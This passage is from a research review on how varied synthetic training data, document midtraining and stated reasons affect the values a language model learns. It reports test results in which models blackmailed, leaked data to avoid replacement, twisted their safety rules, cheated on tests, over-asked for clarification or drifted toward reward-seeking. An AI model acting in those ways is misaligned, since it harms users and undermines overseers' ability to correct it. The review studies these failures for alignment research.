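The gain from introspection may not come from varied wording. This stage includes many restatements of the constitution in the model's own words, but it also added 12,000 transcripts of training, 2,000 of them conversations between two copies of the model. Maiya and colleagues found that the conversations' prose was much more varied than that of the self-descriptions, and say that this variety improved the finished model's writing. They did not train a student on a second wording of the same constitution, so their results don't show how much the hand-tuned phrasing mattered.

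### Stock phrases from the generator

Rewording an instruction does not guarantee varied output, because a generator can still repeat the same stock phrasing. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) adapted the Anthropic pipeline to train small add-on sets of parameters that make a model behave more in line with Claude's constitution. Claude Opus 5 wrote the data, including the system prompts in the advice conversations. Its instructions were to vary these prompts and not to open every one with "You are". A survey of the corpus found that 33.6% of the system prompts opened with the label "Deployment context:" instead.

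Lowet and Kurzeja traced the label to a phrase in their template for the generator. They reworded the template and deleted the label and similar stock phrases until each appeared in under 1% of records. In a comparison corpus about careful everyday work, which came from nearly the same pipeline, the most common opening was "This assistant", which began 60% of the system prompts, compared with 11% in the constitutional corpus.

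The trained model did not learn to write the system prompts, but each conversation it was trained on began with one. Lowet and Kurzeja removed the label from these prompts before training. Otherwise, a phrase meant only for the generator would have been a fixed cue in a third of them, much like the constant prefixes that can tie a trait to a phrase. Varying the template would probably have helped here, since the template caused the repetition.

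Other habits come from the generator itself. Kutasov and colleagues had to forbid Claude from using names such as Chen, Sarah and Emily in its documents, and asked it to fix messages in which users introduced themselves by name. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, gave several small models the same instruction to turn web pages into maths problems. Of 10,000 outputs from Qwen 3, 7,619 began with the label "Problem:", whereas SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings.

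In a smaller sample, Qwen 3 always followed the required format, while only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had complete solutions. Yet models pre-trained on SmolLM2's data scored higher, averaging 16.6 against 14.5 across four such instructions. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, though SmolLM2's earlier training on rewriting tasks could also explain it. They also found that rigid formatting correlated only modestly with lower scores (−0.29).

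One remedy is to use several generators. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on data from one generator or several, and found that the models trained on several were better at predicting text written by people. Another remedy is to request several examples at once, so that the generator has its earlier examples in context as it writes. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) found that this consistently improved the diversity and usefulness of the data. Automatically rewriting the generator's prompt to increase diversity also made the data more diverse, but the effect on usefulness depended on the task.

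### What can be inferred without a direct test

A direct test would train one group of models on responses from a single hidden wording and another group on responses from many paraphrases of it, with the same requests, number of responses and number of tokens. No published study of this kind has come to light. The nearest ones each lack something:

- Niklaus and colleagues kept the generator, the source text and the number of tokens fixed while changing the hidden prompt, but their prompts asked for different things, such as tables or summaries.
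- *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) used four versions of an instruction to rewrite an answer. Some also asked for the reasoning behind it, so the content changed with the wording.
- *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) fine-tuned one model separately with an original prompt and with each of 20 paraphrases. These prompts were visible, and they described tasks, not values.

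Two of the prompts that Niklaus and colleagues tested are nearly paraphrases of each other. One asks for a condensed but accurate paraphrase in clear English, and the other for a paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia. Models trained on the results scored 13.17 and 13.14, a difference well within the variation between repeated runs, while scores across all prompts ranged from 11.81 to 15.31. This is weak evidence that changes in content matter much more than changes in phrasing. It is weak because very different instructions can also lead to similar scores, as with a prompt asking for a list of facts, which scored 13.11.

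Before training on the responses, a developer can test whether the wording affects them by having a classifier guess, from a single response, which of two equally likely wordings produced it. If the best possible classifier is right with probability a, the share of responses with any particular feature can differ between the two wordings by at most 2a − 1. At 55% accuracy, for instance, the share that question the bakery's customer figure can differ by at most 10 percentage points. At 50%, the two sets of responses have the same distribution, so mixing them would achieve nothing.

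This limit applies to the training responses, and small differences there might grow when the model meets new situations. A real classifier may also miss differences that the best possible one would find. Maiya and colleagues point to earlier work in which traits passed between models that shared a pre-trained starting point, even though the training text seemed unrelated to those traits. Two sets of responses could look equally frank to a human reader and still produce models with somewhat different characters.

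If the responses do differ, a direct test should separate the effect of variety from that of strength, since a pool may contain weaker instructions than the original. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) offers a way to do this. It trains models to have deliberate quirks and stops each student's training when the quirk appears about as often as in a reference model. If students were matched in the same way for honesty on familiar requests, any difference on unfamiliar ones would be better evidence about the effect of varying the hidden wordings.

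## Is varied wording enough, or must situations and reasons vary too?

A wording pool changes the phrasing of a principle and leaves the rest of the training data alone. Every example might still be a conversation about business advice, and every response might give the same reason for being honest, or none. A developer can vary these things too:

| What varies | Example for the honesty principle |
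|---|---|
| Words and syntax | "Don't deceive users", or "A good assistant never misleads the people it helps" |
| Format and speaker | A blog post that quotes the principle, a podcast host who doubts it, or a short story that never mentions it |
| Situation | A bakery owner asks about a business plan, or the model finds its own mistake in the bakery's accounts |
| Reasons | The bank will notice the false figure, or the owner can't choose well without the truth |

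The rows run from the smallest change to the largest. Researchers can't easily study one row at a time, because a document about a new situation also needs new words. Varied data also tends to contain more text, or text that a model has revised more carefully, so an apparent benefit of variety may come from quantity or quality.

### Why restating a fact makes it usable

The cleanest evidence on rewording concerns facts rather than values. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography covering birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and work location. They trained small language models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on the same questions about the other half.

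| Biographies per person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded but with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and reordered | 96.6% |

All of these models trained for the same number of steps, so a model with five biographies per person trained on each one about a fifth as often. The improvement therefore came from variety rather than the amount of training. The models with one biography per person had memorized the text almost perfectly, but they could rarely use it to answer a question.

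To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read each fact from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier could identify the employer only just before the employer's name appeared. The model had learned to predict the employer from earlier sentences, roughly as "the person with this birthday and this university works here". With reworded and reordered biographies, the classifier could read nearly all six facts soon after the person's name, before any of them had appeared. The variety had tied the facts to the person instead of to the surrounding sentences. By analogy, a model that has seen an honesty principle in only one passage might be able to complete that passage without connecting the principle to a bakery's business plan.

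When the researchers reworded the biographies of only some people, accuracy also rose for people who still had just one version. This is more encouraging than the image experiments, where invariance did not carry over from one class to another. It suggests that restating honesty in many ways might also help a model use a principle about patience. In another test, the researchers mixed questions and answers about half of the people into the original training. Accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with a single biography each, so examples of a fact in use can partly replace variety in how the text states it.

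These models were tiny and had learned nothing about paraphrase beforehand, so a modern model probably needs less help. Also, the only correct use of a fact such as a birthplace is to answer a question about it, whereas a value has to affect what a model does even when nobody has asked about it.

### From paraphrases to different documents

*Believe It or Not* (2025) directly compares paraphrases with more varied text. In its experiments, models were trained on synthetic documents to make them believe invented facts. The number of documents stayed at 40,000 while the number of different prompts used to generate them changed. The least varied set contained only paraphrases of the description of the facts. Variety made little difference on direct questions about a fact, but it greatly improved results on tests of whether the model had connected the fact with the rest of its knowledge.

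Paraphrases were therefore enough to teach a model to state a fact, but not to use it widely. Format alone may not explain the difference, because a news report or textbook chapter can spell out consequences that do not appear in a paraphrase of the original description.

*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) comes closer to separating style from content. Rewriting source documents in many styles gave diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to the rewrites covering much the same topics. The researchers then asked for each rewrite to help answer a particular question, which varied the topics as well. Accuracy rose faster with added text than it had with style changes alone, and it was higher once the synthetic text exceeded 175 million tokens, about 100 times the length of the originals. The comparison used equal amounts of text, so quantity doesn't explain the difference.

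However, some repetition seems to help a model learn, so more variety is not always the best use of a fixed number of training tokens. Apollo Research's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes runs on about 20.5 million tokens in which the model was trained on every document once, or on fewer documents three, five or seven times. In several of these experiments, three passes produced the best recall and the largest change in behaviour, even with only a third as many different documents.

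### Formats and speakers

Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of document for teaching Claude its constitution. Some described Claude, or AI systems in general, as acting in line with it. Others stated that an AI that follows one part also follows the rest. The most effective documents imitated ordinary pre-training text, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on a country's constitution. The researchers credit both the open discussion and the range of formats, but don't report a test that separates their effects.

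They also compared training on documents with training on chat. For each document, Claude invented a user question that a lightly rephrased version of the document would answer. This kept the content almost the same while changing the format and the speaker. Models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it, but their advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

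Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models learn facts mainly from documents, during pre-training, and learn how to use those facts from chat. A model trained on the same material in chat form might learn only that the assistant tends to say such things. If so, converting part of a corpus into conversations would make the corpus more varied but worse at teaching what the constitution contains.

To produce many different documents, the researchers use the fan-out procedure from the first section, in which Claude works from kinds of document to subtypes to drafts. One subtype is a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. Every step comes with a general instruction to use a range of tones, including neutral and critical ones, and to include documents only loosely related to the constitution. Claude can write several documents of one subtype in the same context, which makes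 repetition less likely. After the rewriting step, Claude scores each document for consistency with the constitution, and the developer discards those that score badly.

The fan-out ensures that format and speaker vary before Claude writes the final text. Asking for "a different document" thousands of times would leave both to Claude's default tendencies. But Kutasov and colleagues report no comparison with a simpler procedure, so it isn't clear how much the fan-out contributes.

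Larger corpora worked better. Before this training, a model committed blackmail in more than 60% of runs of a fictional test. A varied corpus of more than 300 million tokens reduced the rate to 25%, and it was still falling at 350 million. In one set of experiments, adding about 12,000 fictional stories, or 30 million tokens, cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories showed an AI handling ordinary difficult conversations, and none were written to address blackmail.

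These results don't separate quantity from variety, because a larger corpus also contains more subtypes and situations. The smaller corpora also weren't random samples of the larger ones, although the researchers expect that difference to matter little. Separating quantity from variety would require training on 300 million tokens drawn from a few subtypes and on the same amount drawn from thousands.

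### Contexts and decisions

A situation has two parts that a developer can vary separately, the decision a model has to make and the context around it. *Broadening the training set for alignment* explains this distinction by analogy to teaching a network to recognize forks. Unusual lighting changes only the context, whereas a fork with two prongs raises the question of what counts as a fork. For honesty, a developer could change the context by moving the business plan from a bakery to a garage, or change the decision by asking the model to report its own mistake.

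Kutasov and colleagues varied only the context. Most of their reinforcement learning exercises for harmlessness contained a harmful request, with a short system prompt or none. They kept each request but added descriptions of tools, which were never useful for the request, and longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described circumstances in which helping might seem acceptable. When the researchers mixed these versions into training, the model improved faster on tests of whether it would commit blackmail or sabotage. They describe the improvement as small but significant.

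The requests stayed the same, so new kinds of request can't explain the improvement. Added variety could explain it, but so could two other changes. A system prompt that appears to justify a harmful request makes the exercise harder, and the tool descriptions make it more like the tests, where the model acts through tools. The researchers added both at once, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

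Varied situations must also include some that don't call for the attribute. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* trained Gemini 3 Flash on examples in which the model responded to vague requests by asking for clarification. Each example was sensible, but the trained model asked for clarification even when asked "What is 1+1?" Rewording the principle would not have prevented this, because the data contained too few clear requests. Similarly, a model trained only on flawed business plans could learn to find fault with every plan.

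Training on realistic situations can have broad effects. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on scenarios chosen to call for beneficial traits. The model improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas outside its training, and the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure. This result supports training on realistic situations, but it doesn't show how much those situations need to vary.

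### What reasons add

Even a wide range of examples can leave open which value they express. Li and colleagues showed this with conversations in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. A liking for either affordable things or American things could explain these preferences. The researchers wrote two specs, one giving each explanation, and generated documents about each spec. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of documents, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

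The two models ended up with different values. The one trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect than training on the documents and then on the cheese conversations.

Bayes' rule shows why rewording the conversations could not have settled the matter. Let D be the conversations, and let A and B be the two values that might explain them. Then

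P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

If both values predict the same cheese preferences, the last ratio is 1 and the conversations don't change the odds. A reworded preference for cream cheese fits both values as well as the original did. Documents that explain the preference change the first ratio on the right, which is the odds before the model sees the conversations. Fine-tuning is not literally Bayesian inference, so this calculation is only an analogy. The same problem arises with honesty, since a frank reply about the bakery's plan could come from honesty, a taste for criticism or a wish to protect the bank. New situations can help distinguish these explanations, such as one where the plan is good and honesty calls for praise.

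Li and colleagues then ran a more serious test, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may soon be replaced and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, with no tools and no threat of replacement. Training on documents about the spec before this fine-tuning reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% for Qwen 2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen 3 32B. With fine-tuning alone, on responses that included reasoning about the spec, the rates were 48% and 14%.

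The documents added 41 million tokens of training, so quantity may explain part of the difference. But more fine-tuning data was a poor substitute. Without the documents, Qwen 2.5 needed about 40 times as many fine-tuning conversations to reach a similar result, and Qwen 3 needed about 60 times as many, or 10 times as many if they included reasoning. With the largest amount of reasoning data, Qwen 3 rarely misbehaved with or without the documents. The spec also discussed self-preservation at length and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence, so the documents covered the motive that the test relies on, although the fine-tuning conversations looked quite different from the test.

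A further experiment compared three specs built on the same five rules. One stated the rules with no explanation, one explained the values behind them, and one divided them into many more specific subrules. The two longer specs had the same length, and the researchers trained on equal amounts of data from all three. Both additions reduced misconduct. They also reduced what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act:

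| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen 2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

The comparison between reasons and subrules is the most informative, because the specs were the same length and the amount of training data was the same. Reasons did more to stop models from twisting the rules, perhaps because stating a rule's purpose leaves less room to reinterpret it. The comparison with the bare rules is harder to interpret, because a short spec provides less material for the generated documents, which were probably more repetitive as well as less informative.

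None of this shows that the reasons must vary. Li and colleagues compared a spec that gave reasons with one that didn't. They didn't test whether many different reasons work better than one reason reworded many times. A developer could reasonably include several reasons for honesty, since a reason such as "the bank will notice" doesn't apply when nobody will notice. But that argument is based on what the reasons mean, and these experiments don't test it.

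The quality of each response can matter more than the variety of examples. As the previous section described, most of the benefit disappeared when Kutasov and colleagues left the final rewriting step out of their advice data, even though the users' dilemmas were just as varied. Rewriting had brought the responses closer to the constitution, so the benefit came from their quality, which can't be measured by counting phrasings, formats or situations.

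### Where the gains disappear

Other researchers have trained on large, varied collections of documents with much weaker results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes an experiment on a model similar to o4-mini. It tested midtraining, the stage of training on documents before fine-tuning. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on two sets of documents. Each set contained 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens in total, including news articles, lectures, textbook chapters and film plots. In one set, an AI chose the aligned action in a difficult scenario, and in the other it chose the misaligned one. The documents also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

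After further training on reasoning, the two models still differed on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. Their scores were mostly similar on more realistic conversations. On tasks with tools, they did not differ significantly on average from each other or from a model trained on neither set. So a range of formats and a stated reason did not guarantee that the lesson would generalize. One likely difference from Li and colleagues' work is that OpenAI left out later training on aligned behaviour to isolate the effect of the documents. Li and colleagues had also found that documents alone were not enough.

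Constitutional midtraining applies the same idea to documents about a developer's constitution. In one experiment on a 120-billion-parameter model, the documents varied in type, subject, framing and the kind of AI system they described. The researchers trained four versions, with the values in a planned order or mixed together, and with or without passages of explicit reasoning. On average, these versions committed blackmail about 18 percentage points less often than a model that hadn't read the documents, and the difference survived later fine-tuning. Neither the order nor the reasoning passages had much lasting effect, even though the passages nearly doubled the amount of text.

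The presence of constitutional content therefore mattered more than its structure. This isn't evidence against variety, because all four versions used the same wide range of documents. It is weak evidence against the claim that any added reasoning helps, though the researchers thought their reasoning passages might not have been precise enough. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the benefits were weaker after fine-tuning when the model had to resist pressure or resolve a conflict. For instance, an advantage in handling two turns of user pressure appeared straight after midtraining but later disappeared.

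Baines and colleagues ran the most demanding tests. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained models on documents about one of these motives, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 assignments. In the ambiguous assignments, the charter and the price pointed to the same crew. The test used cases where they pointed to different crews. The table gives the share of choices that followed the charter for GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model they used:

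| Fine-tuning assignments | After 190 million tokens about the charter | After unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 90% | 37% |
| 2% favour the cheapest crew over the charter | 13% | 5% |

With purely ambiguous data, the charter documents made a difference of 53 percentage points, which agrees with the cheese experiment. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 assignments with ones that favoured price reduced the difference to 8 points. Increasing the charter documents to a billion tokens raised the 13% only to 17%, so adding more documents offered little protection.

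The odds formula helps explain this. The ambiguous assignments have a ratio of 1, so thousands of them leave the odds unchanged. If each of the 164 others is only 1.1 times as likely under the profit motive as under the charter, together they multiply the odds in favour of profit by 1.1¹⁶⁴, or about six million, which could overturn a very strong prior belief. But the formula doesn't explain why most of the documents' effect also disappeared when Baines and colleagues included equal numbers of assignments favouring the charter and favouring price, since the two groups should have cancelled out.

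This experiment already included varied wording. The fine-tuning prompts came from 90 templates, including memos, letters, tables and telegrams, and the tests used ten others. The 90% score shows that the charter-trained model handled unfamiliar templates well, yet a few conflicting examples were enough to change which motive it acted on. Varying the form of the assistant's answers made no major difference either. A model could therefore be honest under every phrasing and still lose that honesty after training on a small batch of data that rewards flattery.

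The models also often failed to apply rules that the fine-tuning did not demonstrate. The documents covered all seven of the charter's rules for choosing a crew, but the fine-tuning examples depended on only five. Even when every fine-tuning example followed the charter, GLM-4.5-Air applied the other two rules in 53% of relevant cases, compared with 19% for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

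In this experiment, reasons were much less effective without worked examples of the rules. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and ambiguous fine-tuning, charter documents raised the share of choices that followed the charter from 22% to 65%. When the researchers replaced the documents containing worked examples with the same amount of general discussion, the share reached only 37%. The general discussion could still include reasons, such as one document's argument that letting clerks consider factors outside the charter would make their decisions impossible to audit.

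Most of these results come from a single training run in a simple, fictional setting, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading developers have better methods. Their models also tended to choose the cheapest crew before training on documents about any charter, at least when the fine-tuning was ambiguous, so the documents had to overcome that tendency. A principle such as honesty, which is often praised in pre-training text, might be more robust.

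### Does knowing a principle lead to acting on it?

Among the models that Kutasov and colleagues trained, those that recalled the constitution better also answered open-ended questions about values better and committed less blackmail. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had not merely memorized the text. But the models were trained on corpora of different sizes, and a larger corpus could have improved recall and behavior separately. Later reinforcement learning also improved recall without improving the open-ended scores.

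In other projects, models learned information without reliably acting on it. Google DeepMind's first models to go through midtraining could list the traits they had read about, but did not reliably show them in conversation. Apollo Research describes a similar problem, where a model answers direct questions about a fact correctly but ignores the fact during a task. Writing documents about situations closer to the task helped, which suggests that the model had learned the fact but did not connect it with what it was doing.

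Baines and colleagues found the widest gap between knowing a charter and following it. The model fine-tuned on ambiguous assignments and the one that had seen 2% conflicting assignments recited the charter's rules about equally often, and were about equally likely to say that they preferred following rules to making a profit. Yet one followed the charter in 90% of its assignments and the other in 13%. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoted it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

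A model can therefore know a principle without acting on it, so its account of its own values can't replace a test of its behaviour. It could explain under any phrasing why honesty matters and still tell the bakery owner that the plan is ready for the bank.

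## When does variety weaken the lesson?

Each wording that a developer adds to a pool is another chance to state the principle badly. A wider pool can do harm in four ways:

- Some rephrasings drift in meaning, so the generator demonstrates a slightly different attribute.
- Some keep the meaning but elicit the attribute less often.
- A fixed budget leaves fewer examples per wording, which makes a bad wording harder to notice.
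- Variety may favour a different trait that works under every wording, such as pleasing whoever grades the responses.

Drift and weak elicitation matter even for hidden wordings.

### How often rewriting changes the meaning

*C3AI* gives one of the few counts of such errors. The researchers had a language model turn 185 statements from constitutions, a public consultation and psychology into principles of the form "Choose the response that ...", then read every result. They accepted 88.5% as faithful and corrected the other 21 or so. In one error, the model wrote "seems like a friend" about the response instead of the assistant.

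The corrections were small, and the model only had to change the format. Asking for a hundred versions of one sentence probably leaves more room for error, because the model runs out of close paraphrases. If 11.5% of the wordings in a pool of 100 were faulty, and each wording supplied an equal share of 10,000 examples, about 1,150 examples would come from faulty wordings.

According to the error formula, a larger pool of wordings averages out errors in different directions but not a bias that most of them share. Paraphrases of a broad principle may well tend to be too narrow, since a paraphraser can more easily drop part of the meaning, such as calibration, than add a new part.

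### A pool that elicits the attribute less often

Suppose the canonical wording makes the generator frank in 90% of its responses to flawed business plans, while the wordings in a pool average 70%. This can happen even if every paraphrase keeps the original meaning, because some may be less emphatic. If the developer trains on 10,000 unfiltered responses from the pool, 3,000 of them will flatter the user, compared with 1,000 from the canonical wording. A model that reproduces its training data will be frank about 70% of the time instead of 90%. Adding more paraphrases with the same average won't change this.

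The developer can keep only the frank responses. On average, this takes 1/0.7 = 1.43 samples from the pool for each kept example, compared with 1/0.9 = 1.11 from the canonical wording. Collecting 10,000 examples therefore takes about 14,300 samples from the pool, which is practical for short conversations but less so for long tasks with tools.

| Training data | Frank responses | Samples per kept example |
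|---|---|---|
| Canonical wording, no filter | 90% | 1.00 |
| Pool, no filter | 70% | 1.00 |
| Canonical wording, perfect filter | 100% | 1.11 |
| Pool, perfect filter | 100% | 1.43 |
| Canonical wording, imperfect filter | 98.8% | 1.16 |
| Pool, imperfect filter | 95.7% | 1.44 |

The imperfect filter in the last two rows passes 95% of frank responses and wrongly passes 10% of the others. After filtering, flattering responses make up 4.3% of the pool's data and 1.2% of the canonical data. Baines and colleagues found that conflicting examples could overturn most of a model's choices when they made up 2% of the data. A few flattering examples should do less damage here, because the rest of the data all favours frankness, whereas the rest of theirs fitted both motives.

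### What the filter selects for

Filtering also changes other properties of the data. Let w be 1 if the filter keeps an example and 0 if it doesn't, and let z be any other property of the example. Then

average z after filtering = average z before + Cov(w, z) / average w

The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if the kept examples have more of z than the discarded ones. This covariance is a term in the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait in a population.

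Let z be 1 for hard requests, in which the user is clearly hoping for praise, and 0 for easy ones. Suppose half of the requests are hard, and the pool elicits frank answers to 95% of easy requests and 45% of hard ones, for an average of 70%. The covariance is 0.225 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.125, and dividing by 0.7 gives −0.18, so hard requests fall from 50% of the data to 32%. If the canonical wording elicits frank answers to 98% of easy requests and 82% of hard ones, hard requests fall only to 46%. With a perfect filter, both datasets contain only frank answers, but the pool's dataset has far fewer hard requests.

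To avoid this, the developer could resample each request until a frank response appears. With the pool, that takes an average of 1/0.95 samples for an easy request and 1/0.45 for a hard one, or 1.64 overall. The 1.43 figure therefore applies only if the developer accepts an easier mix of requests. With the canonical wording, the same procedure takes an average of 1.12 samples.

The filter also makes the pool less varied. If half the wordings elicit frankness 90% of the time and the other half 50%, the stronger half supplies 64% of the kept examples.

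Style can change in the same way. If blunt responses pass more often than tactful ones, the filtered data become blunter, even if the developer never asked for bluntness. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation to study this effect in reinforcement learning. In its simulation, reward depended only on the quality of an action, and a second trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. It could not change if no available action displayed it. This favours variety, because a filter can't promote a form of honesty, such as volunteering one's own mistakes, unless some wording elicits it.

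Discarding bad responses may not remove everything that a weak wording contributes. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that filtering supervised fine-tuning data often fails to remove an unwanted trait. They studied three traits of a Gemini model, including blackmail in a contrived test and confusion about dates. For some small sets of prompts, these two traits disappeared when a different teacher model wrote the responses, but not when the prompts were dropped. Engels and Nanda conclude that it is easier to pass on a behaviour the teacher already has than to filter one out.

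This result comes from comparing different teachers, not one teacher under different instructions, so it is only suggestive evidence about wording. It still favours choosing wordings that strongly elicit the attribute over relying on a filter to improve a weak pool.

### Positive and negative principles

*C3AI* also labelled its 185 principles as positive (what a response should do) or negative (what it should avoid). It then had Llama 3 8B choose between two responses under each principle in 1,800 conversations, and compared the model's choices with people's. The odds of agreement were 1.27 times as high under positive principles, which would raise an agreement rate of 55% to about 61%. The model's choices agreed with people's slightly less often under principles that described a trait, such as being reliable, than under those that described an action (odds ratio 0.95).

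After training, the pattern seemed to reverse. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on 11,230 conversations from a harmlessness dataset, drawing principles at random from the 58 in Anthropic's constitution. A separate model then compared the fine-tuned model's answers with the original model's, judging by one principle at a time. The fine-tuned model won 62% of comparisons on a negative principle about caution with medical advice, but only 25% on a positive one about putting humanity first. It won 34% on a positive principle called "Helpful Honesty", so training had made the answers worse by that standard.

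Framing may not be the cause, because the positive and negative principles weren't rewordings of each other. A negative principle about ethical sensitivity had the lowest win rate, 23%. Training on conversations about harm also gives principles of caution an advantage. Low agreement with people's choices doesn't necessarily mean that a model failed to follow a principle. A principle against giving financial advice matched people's choices only 51% of the time, but a model could follow it perfectly and still disagree with people who wanted the advice.

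These results suggest that how well a wording helps a model choose between answers may not predict how well it works in training, so a developer who ranks a pool of wordings by the first measure still needs to check the second. The results don't establish which framing is better.

### Specific and general principles

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested how specific a principle should be. They trained preference models to discourage statements expressing, for example, a desire for power or self-preservation. For one model, they wrote four principles for each of five traits and drew one at random for every comparison. For another, they used only general guidance to do what is best for humanity.

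The general version was slightly worse at discouraging those traits. But it was better at detecting ordinary harmfulness than a preference model trained on human feedback, and an assistant trained against it was almost as harmless as one trained with a more detailed constitution. Recognizing many of the traits required large models. Kundu and colleagues conclude that a general principle can partly replace a long list, while specific principles give finer control.

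Later results are broadly consistent with this. The 8-billion-parameter model in *C3AI* did badly on abstract principles, as expected if only large models can apply them. Li and colleagues found in 2026 that dividing rules into more specific subrules reduced misuse of the rules, but explaining the rules reduced it more.

A paraphraser may replace a specific principle in the wording pool with a general one, or the reverse, without the developer noticing. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* explains that a model fills in the meaning of a general principle from its training data, which can bias the model in ways that are hard to detect before deployment. Given "Be good to the user," for example, the generator has to decide whether the bakery owner needs criticism or encouragement. Mixing that sentence with "don't hide flaws from the user" varies the content of the lesson as well as its phrasing.

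The right level of detail may also depend on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, Wichers and colleagues got their best results from inoculation prompts that described the exact form of cheating in the data. Anthropic found that general prompts worked well in on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from responses it has just generated.

One proposed explanation depends on what caused the bad behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the responses already exist, so the prompt has to account for everything wrong with them. If a response both cheats on a test and insults the user, a prompt that only requests cheating doesn't explain the insult, and the model may learn to insult people in general. In on-policy training, if a well-behaved model cheats under a prompt, the prompt probably caused the cheating. Reinforcement then strengthens the connection between the prompt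 and cheating, and the cheating is likely to stop once the developer removes the prompt.

Suppose a model cheats in 2% of attempts without a particular prompt and in 40% with it. The prompt then causes at least 38 of every 40 cases of cheating that occur under it, or 95%. Even a vague prompt can cause such a large share of the cases if the behaviour is otherwise rare.

If the explanation is right, the same mechanism would be a drawback for honesty. Suppose a visible wording raises frankness from 60% to 95%. Then at least 35 of every 95 frank responses, or 37%, depend on the wording. Reinforcing them partly strengthens a connection between the wording and frankness, which is useless once the wording is gone. Drawing from a pool would spread that connection over many phrasings, but the model might still be more honest when asked to be. Both the explanation and its extension to honesty need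 a direct test.

### Fewer examples of each wording

If 10,000 examples are divided evenly among ten wordings, each wording gets 1,000 examples, but with 1,000 wordings each gets only ten. Having fewer examples per wording need not slow learning if the responses are equally frank under every wording. All of the examples then teach the same behaviour, so their total number matters more than the number per wording.

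Checking the pool is harder because each wording needs many graded responses. A wording that elicits frankness 70% of the time will still produce at least nine frank responses out of ten about 15% of the time, so ten responses can't reliably distinguish it from a wording that elicits frankness 90% of the time. Estimating a rate near 70% with a standard error of five percentage points takes 84 responses per wording, or 840 for ten wordings and 84,000 for a thousand. Estimating the average of the whole pool takes only about 84 responses in total, if each uses a freshly drawn wording. A developer can therefore learn from a small sample that a large pool is weak, but not which wordings are responsible.

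*C3AI* offers some evidence that a smaller set of principles can be enough. The researchers selected 15 of Anthropic's 58 by removing redundant ones and keeping those that grouped consistently with others. They then fine-tuned a second model on the same number of conversations, which gave each principle about 750 examples instead of 190.

| Test | 58 principles | 15 selected principles |
|---|---|---|
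| Resisting jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Exaggerated caution (lower is better) | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Refusing misuse (higher is better) | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| General knowledge (higher is better) | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Mathematics (higher is better) | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The model trained on the smaller set resisted jailbreaks much better and did about equally well on the other tests. The researchers trained only one model on each set and didn't try 15 randomly chosen principles, so the improvement could come from the choice of principles, their number or chance. The principles also differed in content, so this tests a shorter constitution more than a smaller pool of wordings.

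### A different trait that works everywhere

Randomization favours whatever works throughout training over what works only in some examples. In the toy model of cue weights, the general weight stood for the intended attribute, but the arithmetic would be the same for any other trait that produced equally good results under every wording.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines this problem in reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. A model can use the strategy of working out what its grader rewards on any task, so it is more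 widely useful than a trick for passing one kind of test.

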